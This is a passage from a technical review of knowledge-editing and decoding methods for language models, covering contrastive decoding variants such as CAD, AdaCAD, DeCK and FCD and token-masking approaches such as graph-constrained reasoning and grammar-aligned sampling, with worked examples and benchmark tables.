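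Restoring the stack would be of limited help, because the global verifier checks whether the chain has found an answer, and a wrong chain usually finds one. The chain through Cairo, for example, ends with "Africa is the answer", so the program would not go back. Such failures should produce right answers with wrong chains as well as wrong answers. There is some sign of this in a test by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who ran DeepEdit on Llama-3-8B with one question's edits in memory at a time. Its hop-wise accuracy was less than a third of its multi-hop accuracy.

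## Shifting token probabilities towards the new fact

DeepEdit can add "George Orwell died in the city of Bucharest" to a chain of reasoning, and in-context editing can put the sentence in the prompt. Either way, the model still picks its next token from its own probabilities, and "London" may remain the most likely choice because so much training text places Orwell's death there. Contrastive decoding changes those probabilities, but it is a soft constraint, so "London" remains possible.

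### Amplifying the effect of the fact

For each token, the program runs the same model without and with the new fact, which gives the prior distribution, p_pri, and the context distribution, p_ctx. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which combines the two:

q(y) ∝ p_ctx(y) · (p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y))^α

Here y is a candidate token, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the fact made more likely and below 1 for the rest, and α sets how strongly the ratio affects the result. With α = 0, CAD is ordinary decoding. The program adds the token it picks to both prompts and repeats the calculation.

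When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two" even though it was given a document listing wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Shi and colleagues measured such failures with NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages. In NQ-Swap, the answer in each passage is replaced with another name. LLaMA-30B gave the substituted name in 9.6% of cases with ordinary decoding and in 37.7% with context-aware decoding (CAD) at α = 1. Its score on the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which was already good at the task, lost three points on the original passages, and later tests showed that this small loss was a sign of a larger problem.

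### The threshold at which the answer flips

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, place CAD and its successors in one family:

q(y) ∝ p_pri(y)^(1−τ) · p_ctx(y)^τ

At τ = 0 the fact has no influence, and τ = 1 is ordinary in-context editing. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two distributions. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the context distribution and penalise tokens that were probable without the fact. CAD uses τ = 1 + α.

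The log-odds of two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, show which one wins. Let ℓ_pri be the log-odds of the new token over the old one without the fact, and ℓ_ctx the log-odds with it. The rescaling cancels out, which leaves a straight line in τ:

ℓ(τ) = (1 − τ)ℓ_pri + τℓ_ctx

The line crosses zero at the reversal threshold, where the preference flips:

τ* = ℓ_pri / (ℓ_pri − ℓ_ctx)

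Suppose that "London" and "Bucharest" are single tokens. Without the edit, the model gives London a probability of 0.90 and Bucharest 0.02. With the edit in the prompt, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40. The edit makes Bucharest twenty times as likely, but London is still more likely. The log-odds of Bucharest over London are ln(0.02/0.90) ≈ −3.81 without the edit and ln(0.40/0.50) ≈ −0.22 with it, so the threshold τ* is about 1.06. Ordinary decoding, with τ = 1, falls just short of this threshold, so London remains the top token. CAD with α = 1 has τ = 2, where the log-odds are 3.36 and Bucharest is about 29 times as likely as London.

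Interpolation cannot produce the new answer here, because τ* is above 1. When the fact already makes the new token more likely than the old one, τ* lies between 0 and 1 and ordinary decoding is enough to choose the new token over the old one without extrapolation. Extrapolation is therefore useful when an edit brings the new token's probability close to the old token's but not above it.

### Adjusting the strength token by token

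A fixed α applies to every token of every answer, including those the edit does not concern. In *ADACAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that CAD intervened about as much even when there was nothing to correct. They measured how far CAD reordered the twenty most likely tokens, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.56 when the passage contradicted the model and 0.57 when it agreed. In theory, supplied text with no bearing on the next token has no effect, because the two distributions are equal and their ratio is 1.

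AdaCAD replaces α with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. In the Orwell example, the divergence is about 0.19 if all other tokens are treated as a single token. AdaCAD therefore uses τ ≈ 1.19 and favors Bucharest by 1.6 to 1.

COIECD (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*) sorts tokens into conflicting and non-conflicting ones. With the default α = 1, it applies CAD to the conflicting tokens and ordinary decoding to the rest. To sort them, it compares each token's surprise, −log p_ctx(y), with the entropy of the prior distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty without the fact. But the printed formula passes these differences through softmax, where the entropy cancels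 because it is the same for every token. The sorting therefore depends only on the context distribution. With the default settings, the leading tokens count as conflicting if at least one rival has more than a quarter of the top token's probability.

London and Bucharest meet that condition with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, so COIECD acts like CAD. At 0.80 and 0.10 they would not, and COIECD would leave London as the most likely token. The rule therefore misses edits where the old fact is much more probable than the new one, which may explain why COIECD gains so little on NQ-Swap.

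*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) mixes the distributions with a weight λ, which has the same role as τ. It computes λ from the divergence between the distributions, the change in entropy, and the top token's lead over the second in the context distribution. Because λ cannot exceed 1, CoCoA could never flip the Orwell answer under the published formula. With the default settings, the narrow lead of 0.10 pushes λ almost to zero, and London wins by 45 to 1, as if there were no edit. The paper also describes a high conflict score as raising λ, but in the formula it lowers λ.

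According to Jiang and colleagues, the public code instead fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a CAD-like term, which makes τ = 1.5. The reported results presumably come from this code. The table gives those results for Llama-3-8B, as percentages of exactly matching answers, next to each method's odds in the Orwell example.

| Method | τ for Orwell | Bucharest to London | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
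| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| CAD | 2 | 29 to 1 | 36.0 | 77.9 |
| COIECD | 2 | 29 to 1 | 43.4 | 51.2 |
| AdaCAD | 1.19 | 1.6 to 1 | 45.5 | 62.3 |
| CoCoA (public code) | 1.5 | 4.8 to 1 | 49.3 | 79.2 |

AdaCAD avoids CAD's loss on ordinary passages but keeps only about half of CAD's gain on altered ones. CoCoA appears to avoid both problems, but when Jiang and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B, it scored 22.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 31.6% for ordinary decoding. Their scores for ordinary decoding also differ from those in the table, so differences in prompts and scoring rules must account for some of the disagreement.

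### DeCK and stubborn facts

CAD and the adaptive methods were built for questions about a passage. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to knowledge editing. It uses "stubborn knowledge" for old facts that the model still prefers when the edit is in the prompt. In one example, the edit makes English the official language of France. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the edit raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, which left "French" ahead by 0.516. These figures give τ* ≈ 1.08, very close to the value in the invented Orwell case.

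Their method, DeCK, has three parts. It first raises the scores of tokens related in meaning to the edit. It then discards every token whose probability is below 1% of the top token's. It ranks the remaining tokens by

log p_enh(y) − γ log p_pri(y)

where p_enh is the context distribution after the first step and γ is 0.2. Without that first step, this produces the same ranking as the power family with τ = 1/(1 − γ), or 1.25, which would be enough for the French example. It would not be enough for another of the paper's failed edits, which moves London to Australia. There the old answer, "Europe", kept a lead of 4.6 in the logits, and τ* is about 1.51. The first step would have to supply the rest.

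Bi and colleagues added DeCK to IKE, which puts the edits and worked examples in the prompt. In the main test, the memory held only the edits for the question being asked. The table shows multi-hop accuracy in percent.

| Model | 3K, IKE | 3K, with DeCK | Hard, IKE | Hard, with DeCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.4 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 63.8 | 84.6 | 55.2 | 89.7 |
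| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.6 | 54.7 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.1 | 46.7 | 15.6 | 19.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 219% is the rise from 14.3% to 45.7%. MQuAKE-hard suits DeCK, as it suits DeepEdit, because every hop has an edit. The gains also shrink when the program has to search for the edits. With the full memory, DeCK raised IKE's score on Llama-2-7B-chat from 20.7% to 22.4% on MQuAKE-3K and slightly lowered it on MQuAKE-2002. MeLLo's score rose more on MQuAKE-3K, from 32.6% to 43.1%, but only from 5.1% to 5.8% on MQuAKE-hard. Amplification cannot help if the right fact is not in the prompt, and it strengthens the facts that are there whether or not they are relevant.

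Most of DeCK's gain on Llama-2-7B-chat comes from the contrast. Without the first step, the MQuAKE-3K score was 89.1%, 3.7 points above IKE alone. But accuracy depends on the strength of the contrast. At γ = 0.5, which corresponds to CAD with α = 1, accuracy fell to 80.2% on the 7B model and 48.5% on the 13B model, well below IKE alone.

Bi and colleagues also examined cases where the new token ranked second under IKE. With DeCK, its average rank on the 7B model was 1.6, so at least about 40% of these tokens moved into first place. On questions that IKE had failed more than two-thirds of the time, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 55.9%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates DeCK's advantage, because the researchers selected questions that IKE often failed.

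### When the supplied fact is false

CAD amplifies errors as strongly as corrections because its formula doesn't depend on whether the new fact is true. Orwell died in London, but "Bucharest" is the right answer in a benchmark because the edit defines it as right. In a working system, the same sentence might be in the edit memory because someone made a mistake, or because a rule derived it from another error. The probabilities, τ*, and the odds of 29 to 1 would all be the same.

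Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to test both cases. They collected 6,471 facts, each with three phrasings of a question, a passage with the right answer and a passage with a wrong one. They then asked each model all three questions without a passage. A fact counts as known if the model gets all three right and unknown if it gets all three wrong, and they leave out the rest. This produces three tests of 400 questions each:

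- In correction, the model does not know the fact and the passage is right.
- In resistance, the model knows the fact and the passage is wrong.
- In agreement, the model knows the fact and the passage is right.

The scores below show the percentage of answers that match exactly. They include results for Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which Jiang and colleagues designed to do well on all three.

| Model | Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
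|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary decoding | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| | CAD | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |
| | AdaCAD | 51.50 | 3.25 | 48.50 |
| | ARR | 75.00 | 33.25 | 76.75 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary decoding | 91.25 | 5.25 | 82.75 |
| | CAD | 70.50 | 0.25 | 25.00 |
| | AdaCAD | 91.00 | 2.25 | 83.25 |
| | ARR | 88.00 | 22.50 | 82.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary decoding | 89.50 | 1.00 | 86.00 |
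| | CAD | 25.75 | 0.25 | 36.25 |
| | AdaCAD | 81.25 | 0.75 | 82.25 |
| | ARR | 85.75 | 15.75 | 88.25 |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary decoding | 86.50 | 1.75 | 93.75 |
| | CAD | 66.00 | 0.50 | 72.50 |
| | AdaCAD | 85.25 | 1.75 | 93.25 |
| | ARR | 84.25 | 17.00 | 93.75 |

With ordinary decoding, the models almost never resist a false passage. When a passage named Lyon as the capital of France, all four answered "Lyon". CAD can therefore hardly make resistance worse, but it also does badly on correction, the case it was designed for. The models usually follow a correct passage without CAD, so τ = 2 is far higher than necessary.

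### Over-long, truncated and degenerate answers

CAD also lowers scores on ordinary questions whose passages are correct. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B's score with CAD fell from 31.61% to 14.76% on Natural Questions and from 54.40% to 18.55% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.35% to 21.85% on Natural Questions.

Many of the errors arise because the formula applies to every token, including the one that ends the answer, and have little to do with which fact the model preferred. If the passage makes continuing slightly more likely than stopping, extrapolation enlarges the difference. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama-3-8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it went on to copy a sentence from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B instead stopped too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".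 Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate.

A stray token can get the highest score even when it is very unlikely. Suppose that one has a probability of 0.001 with the Orwell edit and 0.0000001 without it. At τ = 2, its score before rescaling is 0.001² / 0.0000001 = 10, while Bucharest scores 0.40² / 0.02 = 8 and London scores about 0.28. DeCK's filter would remove the stray token, because 0.001 is below 1% of London's 0.50. CAD as published has no such filter.

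Exact matching counts "Sudan" followed by a copied sentence as wrong, so it exaggerates how often CAD gets the fact wrong. But Llama-3-8B's token-level F1 on Natural Questions, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, also fell with CAD, from 47.68 to 30.74.

### What Adaptive Regime Routing recovers

ARR can set τ above or below 1. At each token, it compares the highest probability in the context distribution with the highest in the prior distribution. If the model is more confident with the passage, τ is 1 plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If it is more confident without the passage, τ is 1 minus the divergence, which moves the answer back towards parametric knowledge.

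ARR raises resistance to between 15.75% and 33.25%, from at most 5.25% with ordinary decoding. But the models still don't recover most of the knowledge they lost, since they answered between 71.75% and 94.25% of these questions correctly without any passage. On correction, ARR improves only Llama-3-8B and lowers the other three models' scores by two to four points. Some of Llama-3-8B's gain may come from better-formatted answers. With ordinary decoding, adding a correct passage lowered its score on facts it already knew from 91.00% to 64.75%, which suggests that the passage had disrupted the format of its answers.

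ARR also worsens some ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions fell from 60.35% to 48.38%. Results on instruction-tuned models are mixed. Llama-2-13B-chat's resistance score rose from 0.5% to 11%, but its correction score fell from 77.0% to 59.2%, so its overall score on TriState-Bench went down.

A deeper problem for knowledge editing is that a model's confidence is a poor guide to truth. In the Orwell example, the top probability is 0.90 without the edit and 0.50 with it. ARR therefore sets τ to about 0.81 and favors London by 2.5 to 1, compared with 1.25 to 1 for ordinary decoding. This helps if the edit is a mistake, but it makes a genuine edit harder to apply. A model may have as much confidence in an outdated fact, such as the name of last year's prime minister, as in a correct one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a single confidence gap cannot represent how reliable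 a source is.

A high resistance score is a disadvantage when an editor has checked the memory, because the editor will want the model to follow it every time. An editor who cannot check the memory needs evidence about where each fact came from, which the two probability distributions do not contain.

### Successors in 2026

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) aims to protect answers that were already right. In one example, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model gave the correct answer, Michael Gambon, without the passage, and the passage confirmed it, but CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all changed the answer to Richard Harris. The passage adds little to the probability of a name that was already likely, so the ratio in CAD can favour a name that was unlikely before.

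NWCAD ignores the passage for any token where the two distributions are close and the model is confident without the passage. Otherwise it uses ordinary decoding if the model is confident with the passage, and a contrastive method such as CoCoA if it is not. When the first rule applies and the program always takes the most probable token, the choice is guaranteed to be the same as without the passage. This protects known answers from irrelevant text, but it would also lock in the old answer whenever an edit barely changes the model's probabilities, as with the most stubborn knowledge. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) similarly first predicts whether the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge and applies contrast only if it does.

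Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, change what the program compares. When CAD removes the passage from the prompt, it also removes the instruction to use the passage. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), separates the two effects by running three prompts. One is the full prompt, with next-token probabilities p. Another, with probabilities p_D, tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The last, with probabilities p_E, keeps the instruction but substitutes an unrelated passage. FCD scores each token by

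log p(y) + 1.0 · [log p(y) − log p_D(y)] + 0.5 · [log p(y) − log p_E(y)]

The instruction gets the larger weight because it matters mostly during a conflict. When Lee and colleagues replaced altered passages with the originals, the median effect of the instruction fell by 59% and that of the passage by 31%.

They tested six instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion weights. On passages that contradict the model, CAD raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 and FCD raised it to 67.4. On ordinary passages, CAD lowered the score from 74.7 to 72.6, while FCD raised it to 75.5. CAD's loss is much smaller here than in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and prompts, and the main measure here, F1, is more lenient towards over-long answers. FCD also scored 3.8 points higher than NWCAD, averaged over the two groups of passages.

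FCD follows false passages more closely than ordinary decoding does, so Lee and colleagues advise anyone who retrieves text from sources they do not control to check it before using the method. Their tests don't show how FCD would perform with an edit memory, because every prompt already contained a passage and the program never had to search for one.

### Access and cost

All these methods need the model's next-token probabilities under at least two prompts, and control over which token comes next. A text-only interface provides neither. Tao and Agrawal tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with and without passages, but could not run any of the contrastive methods on them because OpenAI did not expose the logits. Jiang et al. and Wang, Prasad et al. report the same limitation for commercial models.

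A list of the twenty most likely tokens allows only an approximation of CAD, because the list produced without the edit may well omit the new answer. CAD divides by the token's probability without the edit, so at α = 1, a guess of 0.001 instead of 0.0001 would change the token's score tenfold. Like DeepEdit, the program would also need an interface that can continue from a prefix.

None of this is an obstacle with an open-weight model, but each token takes longer to generate. Bi and colleagues report that DeCK increases latency by about 1.6 times, and FCD, with its three prompts, takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. On a text-only interface, the nearest substitute is a firmer instruction. When Lee and colleagues instructed models to follow the passage even if it contradicted the models' prior knowledge, the average score on NQ-Swap rose from 56.9 to 60.3 without changing decoding.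 FCD added another 6.5 points.

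## Forbidding tokens that contradict the supplied facts

In the Orwell example, contrastive decoding with α = 1 makes "Bucharest" 29 times as likely as "London", so random sampling would still produce "London" about once in thirty answers. A hard constraint prevents this by setting the probability of "London" to zero. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), this works with any model that generates text token by token, provided the program can access the whole next-token distribution. Commercial interfaces do not give that access, although some accept an output schema and enforce it on their own servers.

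### Masks, trees and grammars

Before each token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It gives each token v a mask value m(v), which is 1 if the text so far followed by v is the beginning of at least one permitted string, and 0 otherwise. The new distribution is

q(v) = p(v)m(v) / Σ p(u)m(u)

where p is the model's own distribution and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In practice, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes, the program sets the log-probability of a forbidden token to minus infinity.

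When the permitted strings form a finite list, the program can store them in a prefix tree, or trie, in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the list contains two chains of facts about the novel *1984*, with both Bucharest edits in force:

```
1984 → writer → George Orwell → city of
    ├─ death → Bucharest → continent → North America
    └─ birth → Motihari → continent → Asia
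```

The model's probabilities affect the output only where the tree branches, such as after "city of", where the next word can be "death" or "birth". If it is "death", the next name has to be Bucharest. The model may give London a probability of 0.90 and Bucharest 0.02, but the mask removes London and the rescaling raises Bucharest's probability to 1.

A tree cannot hold an infinite set, such as all valid computer programs. For such a set, the developer writes a grammar, which gives the rules for building permitted strings, and a parser uses it to determine which symbols may come next as the text grows. These symbols are units such as keywords and brackets, but one of the model's tokens may cover half a keyword or two symbols at once. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such systems. A tree avoids the mismatch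 because it stores the permitted strings as the model's own tokens.

### From required words to required facts

Earlier work on constraints mostly forced words into a text. In *Constrained Abstractive Summarization*, Mao, Ren and colleagues (2020) extracted key phrases from a news article and prevented the decoder from ending the summary until all of them had appeared. In one case, the unconstrained model wrote that the singer Tom Jones was returning to the BBC's *The Voice UK*. With "ITV" as a required word, it named the right broadcaster. The researchers checked 50 constrained summaries by hand and found 34% were more consistent with the facts than the unconstrained versions and 14% were less so.

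A decoder can include a required word but give it the wrong role in the sentence. To address this, Chen, Yang and Wan's *Relation-Constrained Decoding for Text Generation* writes each constraint as two words and the relation between them, for example that "fancy" describes "phone". In their test, a decoder that required only the words included 99.8% of them but got only 67.4% of the relations right. Their method, which also checks relations during generation, got 79.3% right. It only lowers the probability of a word that would form the wrong relation, so the constraint is soft.

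### Reasoning along the paths of a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, so a chain of facts is a path through the graph. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, use such paths as the permitted strings. Their method, GCR, works as follows:

1. A program finds the entities that the question names and collects every path of up to two hops from them in Freebase, a large public graph.
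2. It writes each path as a line of text and stores the lines in a prefix tree.
3. A small language model reads the question and writes a path, with the mask switched on.
4. The mask switches off, and the same model proposes an answer based on the path.
5. A larger general model reads the ten best paths and proposed answers and gives the final answer.

The larger model is frozen, but Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the small one on about 210,000 examples of questions with useful paths. The table shows how much the results depended on this fine-tuning. It gives the share of questions in WebQSP, a question set about Freebase, for which the output included at least one correct answer. ChatGPT gave the final answer in every row.

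| Model that writes the paths | Preparation | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ChatGPT alone) | None | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Examples in the prompt | 41.1 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Fine-tuning | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 92.7 |

The models without fine-tuning wrote their paths under the same mask, so every path existed in the graph. Yet ChatGPT did worse with those paths than with no graph, presumably because most of the paths had little to do with the question. This is the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to edit knowledge without changing the weights, because the mask keeps a frozen model on real paths but doesn't help it choose relevant ones.

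With fine-tuning, GCR scored up to 75.8% on Complex WebQuestions, a harder set, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier method tested. It took 3.6 seconds per question on WebQSP, compared with 16.1 seconds for a method that calls a model repeatedly to explore the graph.

### What the mask guarantees

Constrained decoding guarantees that every finished output belongs to the permitted set. With a grammar, though not with a finite tree, an output may be cut off before it is finished, because the model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit.

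Luo and colleagues report that all of GCR's paths on correctly answered questions existed in the graph, which follows from the design. When they removed the mask, the share of correct answers on Complex WebQuestions hardly changed, but only 48.1% of those answers came with a path that existed. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unmasked model wrote a path to Tampa but correctly answered Mobile. On WebQSP, removing the mask lowered both measures. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, treats answer correctness and path existence as separate properties and notes that GCR's mask covers neither the proposed answer nor the final one.

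GCR can follow a permitted path that does not answer the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents, it followed a real path to her position in government and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane. The graph can also lack the needed fact. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, GCR answered "Ken Barlow" because Freebase did not link the actor to the role. Luo and colleagues say their term "zero hallucination" means only that the graph contains the path, and that graphs have gaps and errors.

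The mask also doesn't show that the model understood the question. The program builds the tree from the entities named in the question, so "In which continent did the writer of *1984* die?" and "In which continent was the writer of *1984* born?" produce the same tree. A model that confuses the two can answer the first with "Asia", where Orwell was born, and the mask will allow it. A path may also support an answer without proving it. GCR found the historian Niall Ferguson's wife by going from him to one of his children and from the child to the other parent. The answer was right, but the same path would lead to the wrong person for anyone who had a child with someone other than their spouse.

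Later systems add other checks. According to the survey, Decoding on Graph updates its tree as the model writes, and OntGQA allows only relations whose types fit together. A type check would rule out asking for a city's writer, but it would not rule out asking for an author's city of birth when the question is about his city of death.

### Turning an edit into a change to the graph

To apply an edit, the program replaces the old triple in the graph with the new one, as KEDKG does, and then rebuilds the tree. Once both Orwell edits are in the graph, no path from Orwell through "city of death" can reach London. Luo and colleagues did not test edits, but they did test the fine-tuned model on unseen graphs without further training. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 79% to 85% on commonsense questions and from 64% to 66% on medical ones. Each test had only 100 questions, so the medical gain is two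 questions.

Freebase or a similar graph may record Orwell's country of death, the United Kingdom, separately from his city of death. If the editor changes only the city, the path from Orwell to the United Kingdom to Europe stays in the tree, and the mask still permits the old answer. Deriving the implied changes with rules, as RULE-KE does, matters more here because the program allows whatever is in the graph.

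The second difficulty is depth, because the Orwell question needs three hops and GCR's tree stops at two. A deeper tree is possible, but the number of paths grows roughly as E^L, where E is the average number of links per entity and L is the number of hops. In the WebQSP tests, accuracy peaked at two hops and fell at three and four, as more irrelevant paths entered the tree. Luo and colleagues suggest splitting long questions into shorter ones, but this brings back the risk of edit skipping.

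The third problem is that cached trees can become outdated. Luo and colleagues propose building trees for popular entities in advance and caching them to save time. An edit to Orwell's place of death affects the trees for *1984*, *Animal Farm* and any other entity linked closely enough for its tree to include him. Until the program rebuilds all of these trees, some will still strictly enforce the old fact instead of the new one.

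### StruEdit: keeping the relations and replacing the entities

*StruEdit* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also answers from an edited graph, but without a token mask. The model first writes a chain of reasoning from its parametric knowledge. StruEdit keeps the starting entity and the sequence of relations and discards every other entity, whether or not an edit contradicts it. For the Orwell question, this leaves "1984" and the relations "writer", "city of death" and "continent". The model then picks the closest match to the starting entity from a list of the graph's entities. At each hop, it matches the next relation in the sequence to the closest one that leaves the current entity, and the graph supplies the next entity.

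The method therefore runs on a black-box model. A program can confirm that each choice was on the list, which gives much the same guarantee as a mask. The model is never asked for the city, so it doesn't have to choose between London and Bucharest.

The table gives multi-hop accuracy in percent with all edits in the graph or memory.

| Model and method | MQuAKE-3K | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
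| Llama-2-7B-chat, DeepEdit | 11.2 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, StruEdit | 52.1 | 67.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, DeepEdit | 38.0 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, StruEdit | 62.7 | 85.3 | 75.5 |

The table above takes DeepEdit's GPT-3.5 scores from the DeepEdit paper. The StruEdit paper swaps the scores for MQuAKE-2002 and MQuAKE-hard, but StruEdit leads by a wide margin either way. It was also faster, taking 2.4 seconds per four-hop question with Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19.6 for DeepEdit.

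However, the comparison favours StruEdit because Bi and colleagues built its graph from MQuAKE's own triples. StruEdit discards the model's entities, so the graph must also supply the unedited facts, such as who wrote *1984*. DeepEdit had only the edits and relied on the model for the rest. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to maintain a graph that covers every fact a user might ask about, and a missing fact would break the reasoning chain even if the model could have supplied it.

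StruEdit also assumes that the model's relations are right and that only the entities go out of date. In a separate test on MQuAKE-2002, GPT-3.5 scored 97.4% when Bi and colleagues supplied the chains in structured form, but 85.3% when it had to work out the relations from an ordinary question. They attribute the drop to errors in extracting entities and relations.

### How masking distorts the model's preferences

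A mask allows any token that can lead to a permitted string, even if the model is unlikely to write the rest of that string. Suppose only "San José" and "Lima" are permitted. The model gives "San" a probability of 0.6 and "Lima" 0.4 as the first word, and gives "José" a probability of 0.01 after "San". Both first words can lead to a permitted answer, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. Once the program has drawn "San", the mask forbids every continuation except "José", and rescaling raises the probability of "José" from 0.01 to 1.

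To condition on the permitted set, we instead compute the probability of each complete permitted answer and divide by their sum. "San José" has probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and "Lima" has 0.4, so the conditional probability of "San José" is 0.006 / 0.406, or about 1.5%.

| Output | No mask | Mask at each token | Conditioned on the permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| San José | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
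| Lima | 40% | 40% | 98.5% |
| "San" and another word | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |

Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, and without a mask it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write four more zeros.

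The missing quantity is what Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality, c. For a given beginning, c is the probability that the model, left to itself, would complete it to a permitted string. The exact distribution for the next token is

Q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) · c(xv)

where x is the text so far and xv is that text followed by v. In the example, c is 0.01 for "San" and 1 for "Lima", which gives the weights 0.006 and 0.4. Ordinary masking in effect replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero.

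### Corrections and their costs

Computing c exactly is impractical for a large grammar, because it involves every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with the ordinary mask. After each output, it lowers its estimates of c based on how much probability the model had placed on forbidden tokens along the way. In the San José example, a single draw of "San José" would lower the estimate of c after "San" to its true value, 0.01, and the next draw would come from the correct distribution. The first draw is as distorted as with the ordinary mask, so ASAp is little help to someone who wants one answer. With realistic grammars, it can take thousands of samples to start converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025).

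In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS), Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) give up speed to get exact samples from the first accepted output onwards. CARS lets the model write freely and discards any output that breaks the rules. It also records each forbidden continuation it finds along the way and rules it out in later draws. In tests that generated input files for finding software bugs, CARS still rejected 70–95% of its attempts after 100 samples, so each valid output took about 3 to 20 attempts.

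*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a faster approximation. It trains a small model to predict c from the parser's state and the candidate token, while the language model stays frozen. Averaged over the paper's grammars, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the exact one than masking was, by a standard measure of divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp. The small model has to learn each grammar from 1,000 sample outputs, which suits a fixed format better than a tree that changes with every question. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself under the mask.

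For a small tree, no approximation is necessary. The program can run the model over every permitted string, multiply the token probabilities in each and rescale the products, as in the table above. This is practical for a few dozen chains.

But an editor may not want the exact distribution, because it preserves the model's bias toward old facts. In the tree for *1984*, the model might give "death" a probability of 0.7 after "city of" and "birth" 0.3. It might then give Bucharest 0.02 as the place of death and Motihari 0.8 as the place of birth. Ordinary masking follows the death branch 70% of the time. Conditioning compares 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and follows the death branch only 5.5% of the time. The model correctly favored the death branch for a question about Orwell's death, but conditioning shifts the output toward the birth branch because the model gives the edited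 fact a low probability.

GCR could have a milder form of this problem. Its published formula multiplies probabilities by 0 or 1 without rescaling, so it ranks paths by the model's original probabilities, and a path through an edited fact would rank low. Keeping ten paths gives such a path a better chance of being included. Adding the edit to the prompt should also help. If that raised Bucharest's probability to 0.40, as in the contrastive decoding example, conditioning would follow the death branch 54% of the time.

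### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Many applications use masks to enforce a format such as JSON, which arranges data in named fields. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in such a format, and many later papers attributed the drop to the mask.

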